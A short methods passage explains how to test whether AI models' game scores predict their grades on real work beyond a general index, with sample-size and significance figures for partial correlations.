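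To test whether game performance carries over to real work, a researcher would collect each model's game score, its general index (calculated without games) and its grade on real work, then check whether the game score and index together predict the grade better than the index alone. If the partial correlation between game score and work grade were 0.5, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 30 models. With six models, only a partial correlation above 0.88 would be statistically significant.
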